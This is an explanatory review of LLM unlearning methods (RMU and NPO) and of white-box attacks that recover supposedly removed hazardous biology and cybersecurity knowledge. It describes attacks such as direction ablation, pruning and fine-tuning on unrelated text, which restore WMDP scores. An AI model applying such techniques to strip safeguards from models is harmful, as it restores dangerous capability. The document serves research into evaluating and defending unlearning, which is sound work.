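# Robustness of LLM unlearning to white-box attacks: reversing RMU and negative preference optimisation

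## Unlearning, hazardous knowledge and white-box access

Machine unlearning edits a trained model to remove chosen knowledge without training a new model from scratch. Researchers first pursued it for privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers commonly read this right as also covering models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still up for debate. Discarding a model over one deletion request would be extreme, and retraining it for each request is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to remove one person's data from a trained model.

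Large language models added a second motive for unlearning, which is to remove hazardous knowledge. They train on trillions of words of web text, too much for anyone to vet completely, and some of what they learn could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a computer network. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which was designed for hazardous knowledge, pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general-purpose method, lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to a reference copy of the model. After either treatment, a model does little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the targeted subject. This could be because the knowledge is gone, or because it is still in the model but no longer shows in its answers.

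### Why developers want more than refusals

Most developers rely on refusal training. One common technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers and shifts probability from the rejected answer (here, the harmful one) to the preferred answer (a refusal). The hazardous knowledge remains in the model, and a jailbreak, an input that gets round the refusal training, can still elicit it.

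Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* and based their case for unlearning on this weakness, arguing that a jailbroken model cannot output hazardous knowledge it lacks. They also considered keeping hazardous text out of the training data, but objected that an adversary could add the knowledge through further training.

The case for unlearning depends on it actually removing the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs from refusal training or whether both only make knowledge harder to reach. If they do not differ, a developer who chooses unlearning accepts its drawbacks for a safeguard no more robust than refusal training.

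Much cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, so unlearning it makes a model worse at both defence and attack. Li and colleagues suggest structured access, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and the developer lets vetted virologists or security professionals use the original. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise a difficulty that better targeting would not solve. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may still work it out from the harmless chemistry it kept.

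To specify what a model should unlearn, a developer supplies a forget set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set of texts containing the knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues used papers from PubMed as the forget set for biology and passages from GitHub as the forget set for cybersecurity. They also gathered general biology and computing texts for the retain sets, but used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text.

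### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the vector that accumulates these results the residual stream.

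A layer does its work in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. In the usual arrangement, if *h* is the vector that enters the layer,

*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*, earlier tokens)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. The MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the stream. Li and colleagues confined RMU's edits to the MLPs because they take these to be where a model encodes knowledge.

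After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*, where *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*.

Weights are the numbers that define all these operations. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, including the residual stream, are the values the model computes afresh for each prompt. The models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained for *Deep Ignorance*, for example, have 6.9 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

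Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller, chosen dataset, adjusting the weights at each step to reduce the error on that data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources by freezing each original weight matrix *W* and training two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. RMU and NPO are kinds of fine-tuning with unusual objectives, so more fine-tuning is an obvious attack to try against them.

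### WMDP and MMLU

Most results in this field come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published with RMU. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

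The questions deliberately cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The public set leaves out 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is some support for using the public questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, although it comes from one small model.

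The tester takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so even a model that would refuse in conversation produces an answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model used throughout the attack literature, scored 63.7% on biology and 44.0% on cybersecurity before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because the cybersecurity score is much closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

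MMLU measures how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge. It has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, also with four options, and Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% before unlearning. The average can hide large losses in individual subjects. RMU lowered Zephyr's overall score by only one point, but lowered its virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%.

WMDP scores are also an imperfect measure of hazardous knowledge, because models can answer many of the questions without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). An attack that raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 45% may therefore have restored some test-taking habits and little knowledge of biology.

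The same shortcuts also raise the scores of models that know little about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on biological threats. These models still scored about 40% on the full biology set, compared with 52.79% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Without the 405 shortcut questions, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered one 43.2%. A model that knows little about the subject can therefore still score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

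The score also does not measure what a person could do with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The group with models tended to get further through the steps, and a pooled analysis estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

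Results were different for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%. So models of that period, at least, helped novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. WMDP is also computer-based and does not test laboratory work. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge. That is a fair inference for an ordinary model, but for an unlearned one it assumes that unlearning removed the knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

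### Levels of access

An adversary's options depend on how much access the developer gives. With black-box access, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets software send prompts to the developer's servers), the adversary chooses the input and sees the output, sometimes with its probabilities. A fine-tuning API also lets customers upload training examples. The developer trains a copy of the model on them and serves it without releasing the weights.

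An attacker who can download a model's weights has white-box access. They can read any activation, change it while the model runs, delete neurons, use gradients to search for prompts, or fine-tune the model for as long as they can afford to. Łucki and colleagues also assume the attacker has the original model from before unlearning, or an equivalent made by fine-tuning the protection away.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for API access. Their threat model includes customers who fine-tune the model, but the developer can remove any hazardous knowledge this restores by unlearning again before serving it. RMU therefore does not have to survive fine-tuning in this setting. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered, and they stated that RMU does not mitigate the risks of open models.

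White-box attacks on RMU therefore do not refute its developers' main security claim, but they are relevant to another. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations, found that these barely beat chance, and took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call arbitrary modification the defining challenge of open-weight safety, and cite estimates from 2024 that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. A hazardous skill that first appears in a model behind an API may therefore soon be available for download, and a safeguard that works only while the developer keeps the weights private will not protect the downloadable model.

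White-box tests are also informative about closed models. No tester can try every jailbreak, so a model that resists a few hundred prompts may still fail on another. Examining the model's weights and activations gives a more direct measure of what knowledge it retains.

### Three standards of success

People who say that a model has unlearned something may mean any of three things.

The oldest standard compares the edited model with one retrained without the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define it formally in *Position*. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* the rest of *D*. Training involves chance, so retraining on *R* yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model has the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the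 word "unlearning" for methods that meet this standard. They classify NPO as suppressing outputs and RMU as obfuscating internal representations, and they point out that WMDP has no retrained model to compare with.

Retraining is a better standard for privacy requests, where the data to delete are a definite list, than for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spider-Man might still produce a likeness of him, because models generalise beyond their training data. Similarly, a model that never saw a set of virology papers may infer their contents from textbooks. By this standard, a model can also fail for scoring too low. If a retrained model would score 40% on WMDP, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did, an edited model that scores 25% does not match it.

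A second standard requires only that the model not produce outputs that display the knowledge. This may be all that matters to a developer who controls access to the model. It is also the easiest standard to test and to pass, since a test covers only the prompts that someone tried.

The strictest standard for unlearning is that the weights hold no recoverable trace of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define it with a harmless example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but it could have been founded in 1949. If a developer trained a model on text from either world and then completely removed the date, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) must be zero, where *Y* is the answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning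 procedure. This quantity measures how much the edited weights reveal about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not guess from its other knowledge.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. As a working rule, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

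This last standard distinguishes suppression from erasure. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps the model from showing it, while erasure removes it from the weights. Barez and colleagues define the goal of unlearning for safety as a model that neither exhibits the knowledge nor retains it.

Papers differ on how to distinguish suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate category, in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and reserves true forgetting for a defence that holds even against white-box adversaries. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes RMU and NPO as erasure because prompts alone do not recover the knowledge, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. By Deeb and Roger's definition, any knowledge that such fine-tuning uncovers rather than teaches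 afresh was suppressed.

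## How RMU and NPO change a model

RMU and NPO both fine-tune a model to reduce a loss, a number that in practice has two parts. The forget loss falls as the model moves further from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse, or just different, on the retain set. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort twelve unlearning methods by their forget loss. They place NPO among the methods that push a model's output probabilities away from the original's, and RMU among those that disrupt its internal representations. RMU's loss has no term for the model's answers, and NPO's has none for its activations.

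### RMU's forget and retain terms

RMU developed from an earlier method, CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues analysed CUT and found that it worked by making the activation vectors longer and that their direction hardly mattered. They replaced the novice direction with a random one and lost no performance.

Before training, the developer draws a random vector **u** of length 1, whose entries are all zero or positive, and keeps it fixed from then on. Let *M*(*t*) be the activation vector that the model under training produces for token *t* at a chosen layer, and *M*₀(*t*) the vector that a frozen copy of the original model produces at the same place. Then

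forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c*·**u**‖² over the tokens of forget-set text

retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens of retain-set text

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. The forget loss reaches zero only if every token of every hazardous text produces the same vector, *c*·**u**. The activations at that layer would then carry no information about the question. The retain loss is zero as long as the activations on harmless text stay where they were, and α sets how heavily training weighs any drift there.

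For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues measured both losses at layer 7 and trained only the MLP weights of layers 5, 6 and 7. They found that this was enough, and it saves memory. (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the layer that supplies the loss and the layers that are updated independently of each other.) Zephyr has 32 layers, so RMU leaves 29 of them unchanged, along with the attention weights of the other three. If a model encodes knowledge in its MLPs, as Li and colleagues assume, then most of the MLPs that could hold knowledge of biology are untouched. They acknowledge that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

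The coefficient *c* sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. On Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew much longer after about 200 training steps. Those on general biology and computing text stayed close to the original, even though the retain loss used only Wikipedia.

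Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied why *c* and the choice of layer matter. A larger *c* aligns the activations more closely with **u**. RMU is less effective in the middle and later layers because the forget loss fails to converge when the original activations are already longer than *c*. Dang and colleagues also added a fixed disturbance to the activations of three unedited models and measured how much each later layer's output changed. The effect shrank with depth, so a disturbance of a given size does more damage in early layers, which also favours applying RMU there. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), replaces the fixed *c* with a multiple of the original activation's length.

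### Why the model produces gibberish

Dang and colleagues also explain what happens above the edited layers. Suppose training has worked, and a token of hazardous text now has the activation *c*·**u** + **ε**, where **ε** is a small random error. Write *g* for everything the remaining layers compute and *W* for the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. For small **ε**,

logits ≈ *W* *g*(*c*·**u**) + *W* *J* **ε**

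where *J* is the derivative of *g* at *c*·**u**. The first part is the same for every hazardous prompt, and the second is noise. The model therefore picks its next token from logits that have nothing to do with the question, with low confidence, and the result is a wrong or meaningless answer.

The argument assumes that **ε** is random, but RMU's loss only makes it small. A small **ε** that still varied with the question would pass information to the 24 layers above layer 7, none of which RMU edited.

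Łucki and colleagues observed the disturbance in the unlearned Zephyr model by running a question containing the word "virulence" through it and comparing the tokens' activations at layer 7. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The tokens before "virulence" had distinct activations, but from the first fragment of that word onwards, nearly all the tokens had similarities above 0.8. The original model showed no such jump. The later tokens included ordinary words, so the disturbance does not depend on each token being hazardous in itself. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so one trigger is enough to affect the rest of the text. Łucki and colleagues compare this to a step function, because the disturbance starts at the trigger and persists. The pattern becomes less distinct in later layers, and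 by the last layer all the tokens resembled each other to a similar degree, at about 0.3.

Harmless questions can also trigger the disturbance. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelt "sanitizer", wrote meaningless sentences and ended by repeating fragments. Asking about viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious word leads the model to write more such words, each adding to the disturbance. The model's continuation degenerated even when they supplied the beginning of a correct answer.

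They also measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. They had the original Zephyr continue WMDP biology questions, and the perplexity of those continuations was about 1,600 times higher under the RMU model than under the original.

### From gradient ascent to NPO

NPO starts from an older and simpler method. Ordinary training raises π(*y*|*x*), the probability that the model gives answer *y* after prompt *x*, by lowering the prediction loss −log π(*y*|*x*). Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimises

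gradient-ascent loss = average of log π(*y*|*x*) over forget-set examples

in the hope of undoing what training did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show why this goes wrong. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can fall for ever. Nor does the push weaken once the model has stopped giving the answer. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient for an example with input *x* and remaining probability *p* is (1 − *p*)*x*, which is close to its full size when *p* is near zero. Training keeps moving the weights at the same rate, with nothing left to gain. In their experiments the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

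Their remedy borrows from DPO. Let *q* = π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*), the probability of an answer under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy. At the start of training *q* = 1. DPO takes a preferred answer with ratio *q*⁺ and a rejected answer with ratio *q*⁻, and minimises the average of

DPO loss = −(1/β) log σ(β log *q*⁺ − β log *q*⁻)

Here σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

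In unlearning there is an answer to get rid of and no particular answer to put in its place. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget-set answer as a rejected answer without a partner and drop the *q*⁺ term:

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log *q*) = (2/β) log(1 + *q*ᵝ)

The second form follows from the definition of σ. The loss can never go below zero, which already removes one fault of gradient ascent.

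### Why the push weakens

To see how NPO behaves during training, write *r* = log *q*, so that *q*ᵝ = *e*^(β*r*). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

(2/β) · β*e*^(β*r*) / (1 + *e*^(β*r*)) · ∇*r* = 2*q*ᵝ / (1 + *q*ᵝ) · ∇*r*

The reference copy is frozen, so ∇*r* is simply ∇log π(*y*|*x*), which is the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss. NPO therefore takes the same steps as gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight. Putting π and π_ref back in place of *q*, the weight is

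*w* = 2πᵝ / (πᵝ + π_refᵝ)

At the start, π = π_ref, and the factor of 2 in the loss makes *w* = 1. As the answer becomes unlikely, πᵝ shrinks towards zero, and so does *w*.

The constant β controls how soon this happens. As β goes to 0, both πᵝ and π_refᵝ go to 1, so *w* goes to 1 whatever the ratio, and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. The NPO loss also matches the gradient ascent loss, up to a constant. For small β, *q*ᵝ is about 1 + β*r*, so (2/β) log(1 + *q*ᵝ) is about (2/β) log 2 + *r*. The first term is constant, and *r* differs from log π only by the fixed log π_ref.

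If β = 0.1 and an answer's probability has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰ of its original value, then *q*ᵝ = (10⁻¹⁰)^0.1 = 0.1, and *w* = 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The weight is still nearly a fifth of its initial value. The table gives the weight for other values.

| Probability ratio *q* | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.48 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

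The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ can result from a much smaller change in each token. A 50-token answer reaches that ratio if each token keeps, on average, 63% of its old probability.

Zhang and colleagues prove how much NPO's weighting slows a model's movement away from its starting parameters, for logistic regression with forget-set examples that overlap little with one another. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

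A simplified version of the proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Let *b* be the change in the model's score for a forgotten answer. Gradient ascent lowers *b* at a roughly constant rate *C*, so after time *t*, *b* = −*Ct*. NPO multiplies the rate by a weight that shrinks like *e*^(β*b*), which gives *b* = −(1/β) log(1 + β*Ct*). With *C* = 1 and β = 0.1, after 1,000 units of time *b* is −1,000 under gradient ascent and about −46 under NPO. Under NPO, *b* keeps falling, but more and more slowly. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) accordingly describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

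### The retain loss

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B on all the authors and then tried to remove some of them. A method passed if a statistical test on answer probabilities could not distinguish the resulting model from one trained without those authors. When they removed 5% of the authors, only the NPO-based methods passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Its answers about the removed authors were fluent but wrong. This is good evidence for NPO if the standard is similarity to a retrained model, but the test examines only output probabilities, so it would not detect knowledge that no longer affected them.

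Hazardous biology is a much broader target. When Łucki and colleagues first applied plain NPO to Zephyr, the model quickly diverged and scored poorly on the test of general ability. They note that NPO also failed in other work where it was used to unlearn several things in sequence.

A likely reason is that plain NPO's loss has no term that protects anything outside the forget set. This matters less on TOFU, where forgetting 10% of the invented authors means training on only 400 questions about them. Łucki and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate roughly 10,000 questions from the biology forget set, and scientific questions share their vocabulary and much of their reasoning with ordinary biology. NPO gives each answer's gradient a weight near 1 while the answer is still likely, so a broad forget set keeps producing large updates, many of them to parameters that other knowledge also uses.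 Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this on TOFU, where the retain loss mattered more as the share of authors to forget grew.

Łucki and colleagues therefore used a variant that Zhang and colleagues had also tested, NPO+RT:

NPO+RT loss = NPO loss − α · average of log π(*y*|*x*) over retain-set examples

The added term is ordinary training on answers the model should keep. They set β = 0.05 and α = 0.5. Their retain set was half general biology questions and half everyday conversations. Their paper's "NPO" results on Zephyr are for this variant.

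A retain loss can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on TOFU, the model came closer to the retrained one on the removed authors, too. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the specific fact. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

### Scores before any attack

Łucki and colleagues used Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr and trained the NPO version themselves. As a baseline, they also used DPO to train a version to refuse hazardous questions.

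| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| After NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| After DPO | 27.9% | 49.7% |

All three treatments bring the biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and DPO, which only trains refusals, scores lowest. WMDP scores taken before an attack therefore cannot distinguish unlearning from refusal training.

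Differences in training data also complicate the comparison between RMU and NPO. RMU training used the text of scientific papers, not questions. NPO training used questions with four lettered options, the same format as the test, and pushed down answers that began with the correct letter. Some of NPO's drop in test score could therefore come from the model learning to avoid the correct letter in such questions.

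The two methods differ more in their side effects. RMU lowers Zephyr's MMLU score by one point, and NPO lowers it by six. Neither method targeted chemistry, yet the NPO model trained on biology scored 37.0% on the chemistry part of WMDP. Li and colleagues measured 45.8% there for the original Zephyr, and the same after RMU. RMU's side effects are closer to the topics it targets. Besides the loss in virology, the score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%.

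RMU also works on larger models. Li and colleagues used it to lower Yi-34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and Mixtral-8x7B's from 74.8% to 34.0%. MMLU scores fell by two points for Yi-34B and about one for Mixtral-8x7B. Of the three older methods they tried on Zephyr, the one that lowered the biology score most brought it to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points.

Multiple-choice scores can miss damage to a model's free-form writing. Fan and colleagues find that NPO and related methods often make a model forget too much, which breaks its free-form answers to questions about the forget set, and that MMLU does not fully capture this damage. They also find that methods that disrupt representations preserve free-form writing better. This seems to conflict with the gibberish Łucki and colleagues got from RMU, but the finding covers a family of four methods and may not hold for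 RMU on Zephyr.

### What the original papers claimed about robustness

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the outputs of a model trained with NPO matched those of a retrained model. They did not claim that NPO withstands attack, and they left adversarial prompts to future work.

Li and colleagues claimed that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks can recover knowledge unlearned with RMU. At every layer, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. The probes scored near chance, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the knowledge had really been removed.

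Li and colleagues attacked the models with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a chosen reply more likely when added to a prompt. They tested one biology question and one cybersecurity question, both reworded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps. Against the RMU version, it ran for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre chip, and the model still produced gibberish. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and two prompts are weak evidence for a general claim.

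Dang and colleagues explain the result by saying that RMU makes it hard for an attacker to work out which change to the prompt would help, and they count this as robustness. But the same difficulty would make GCG fail on a model that had kept all its knowledge, because GCG searches using gradients that pass through the layers RMU disturbs.

Li and colleagues admitted that their method was vulnerable to fine-tuning on the forget set, which restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score. They tested Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, because Zephyr itself was difficult to fine-tune on plain text. They ran the test with the first release of their method but applied the conclusion to RMU as well. The forget set contains the knowledge that the questions test, so the recovery alone cannot show whether fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

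## Designing a test that tells hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge

Fine-tuning on the forget set, as in Li and colleagues' test, can restore knowledge either by uncovering what was still in the weights or by reteaching it, and only the first counts against unlearning. To tell the two apart, a tester must either keep the attack from supplying answers or measure how much it supplied.

### Attacks that cannot supply the answers

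As a working rule, Łucki and colleagues count recovery as evidence of hidden knowledge only if the attack left the weights unchanged or trained the model on data nearly unrelated to the target. If the weights are unchanged, they must already have contained the knowledge. Training on a handful of unrelated Wikipedia articles does change the weights, but it cannot have taught the model virology.

They treat fine-tuning as the only one of their attacks that can add knowledge. Another attack sets a small share of the model's weights to zero. This alters the model, but it is hard to see how it could teach the model facts.

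An attack can also add information without changing the weights. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a long optimised prompt may carry information about the answers. Removing a direction from the activations carries less of this risk because the attacker removes the same direction for every question, so the edit cannot indicate that the answer to one is B and to the next is D.

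How well fine-tuning separates hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge depends largely on the data. Łucki and colleagues used the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia text. The forget-set runs are the weakest evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model could relearn the material from that data. In their main table, Łucki and colleagues report 62.4% for RMU after fine-tuning on five forget-set examples. Feng and colleagues cite this figure as if the examples came from the retain set, which would make it stronger evidence than it is. Still, five abstracts can hardly contain the answers to most of 1,273 questions, and fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored much of the score.

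Text on an unrelated topic can still resemble the forgotten text in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that models, including ones unlearned with NPO, recover more from training on sentences with a similar structure than from sentences on a similar topic. A tester can therefore train the model on text that copies the form of the forgotten material but leaves out its facts, which makes it hard to attribute any recovery to the model learning those facts again from the training text.

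In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues took an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and an RMU model unlearned on plain text, and fine-tuned each on both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the one used for unlearning. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the tester chose the wrong format. Łucki and colleagues matched the formats, using plain text against RMU and multiple-choice questions against NPO and DPO.

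### Models and scoring

Łucki and colleagues attacked Li and colleagues' own RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so a poor reimplementation can't explain its failures. For the NPO and DPO versions, which Łucki and colleagues made themselves, they did only a limited search over settings such as the learning rate and β. Their NPO results therefore apply to one implementation, and a better-tuned one might be more or less robust.

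The DPO version learned to prefer one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer. It serves as a baseline because if an attack recovers as much knowledge from an unlearned model as from this one, unlearning has added no protection against that attack. It also helps identify weak attacks. Refusal training leaves knowledge in place, so an attack that recovers little from the DPO model is probably weak, and its failure against RMU or NPO would be little evidence that those methods removed the knowledge.

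The tester looks only at which of the four letters is most probable, so a recovered score shows that the model can pick the right letter but not that it can explain the answer. Scores can differ quite a bit if the tester instead compares the probabilities of the answers' full text.

### Recovered share

Scores after an attack are easier to compare as a share of what unlearning took away:

recovered share = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

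The share is 0 if the attack achieves nothing and 100% if it restores the original score. For example, RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. When Łucki and colleagues removed one direction per layer from the activations, which they call orthogonalization and other papers call direction ablation, the score rose to 64.7%. The recovered share is

(64.7 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 34.8 / 34.5 ≈ 101%

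The extra 1% is about four questions out of 1,273, so it does not mean that the attack improved on the original model.

Recovered share depends on the model's accuracy after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the simple gain in accuracy is hard to interpret when two methods start from different scores. Its remedy is to save each model after every pass through the unlearning data, attack every saved copy, and compare copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Recovered share divides the gain by the lost accuracy, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a model that has unlearned more may also be harder to restore.

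An evaluator can also mistake a broken model for a robust one. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 27 points after RMU and by 30 after Adaptive RMU, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Other unlearned versions recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. A low recovered share is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model still does well on a general benchmark such as MMLU.

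### How scores mislead

Chat models are trained on text with markers, called the chat template, that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A tester can present a question with or without the template. This makes little difference to the original Zephyr, which scored 63.5% on biology with the template and 64.4% without it. The effect can be much larger in altered models. One of Łucki and colleagues' early DPO versions, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. Another, trained only without the template, scored 26.2% without it and 38.2% with it. A tester who used only the training format would have concluded that either model was close to guessing.

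Łucki and colleagues responded by using the template on a random half of the training examples for their final NPO and DPO models. The problem also affects attacks. A variant of direction ablation that estimates the direction differently raised the RMU model's score to 53.7% with the template but only 34.1% without it. Measured against the matching baselines, the recovered share is 69% with the template and 12% without it. The main direction-ablation result is stable, at 98% with the template and 101% without it.

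Recovered shares are also only rough for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, because the gap between the original and unlearned models is small. The original Zephyr scored 42.6% and the RMU version 27.7%, a gap of 14.9 points, compared with 34.5 on biology. One point of accuracy therefore changes the recovered share by almost 7 percentage points on cybersecurity and 3 on biology. Sampling error on a test of this length is about two points either way. Li and colleagues measured 44.0% for the same original model, a difference of 1.4 points, or nearly a tenth of the gap. NPO's gap on cybersecurity is smaller still, at 9.9 points.

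O'Brien and colleagues showed that some biology questions can be answered from the options alone. A tester can reduce the effect of luck and of a preference for particular letters by shuffling the four options and checking whether the model is right in all 24 possible orders, which a guesser almost never would be. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes this check on a small model, gemma-2b-it, which answered 172 biology questions correctly in every order. But the model also got 39 of those right in every order without seeing the question. It tended to choose options such as "All of the above", even when they appeared first, and these are usually correct in this benchmark. Shuffling does not remove such clues, but O'Brien and colleagues address them directly by dropping questions that can be answered without reading the question itself.

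### Testing on facts the attacker did not use

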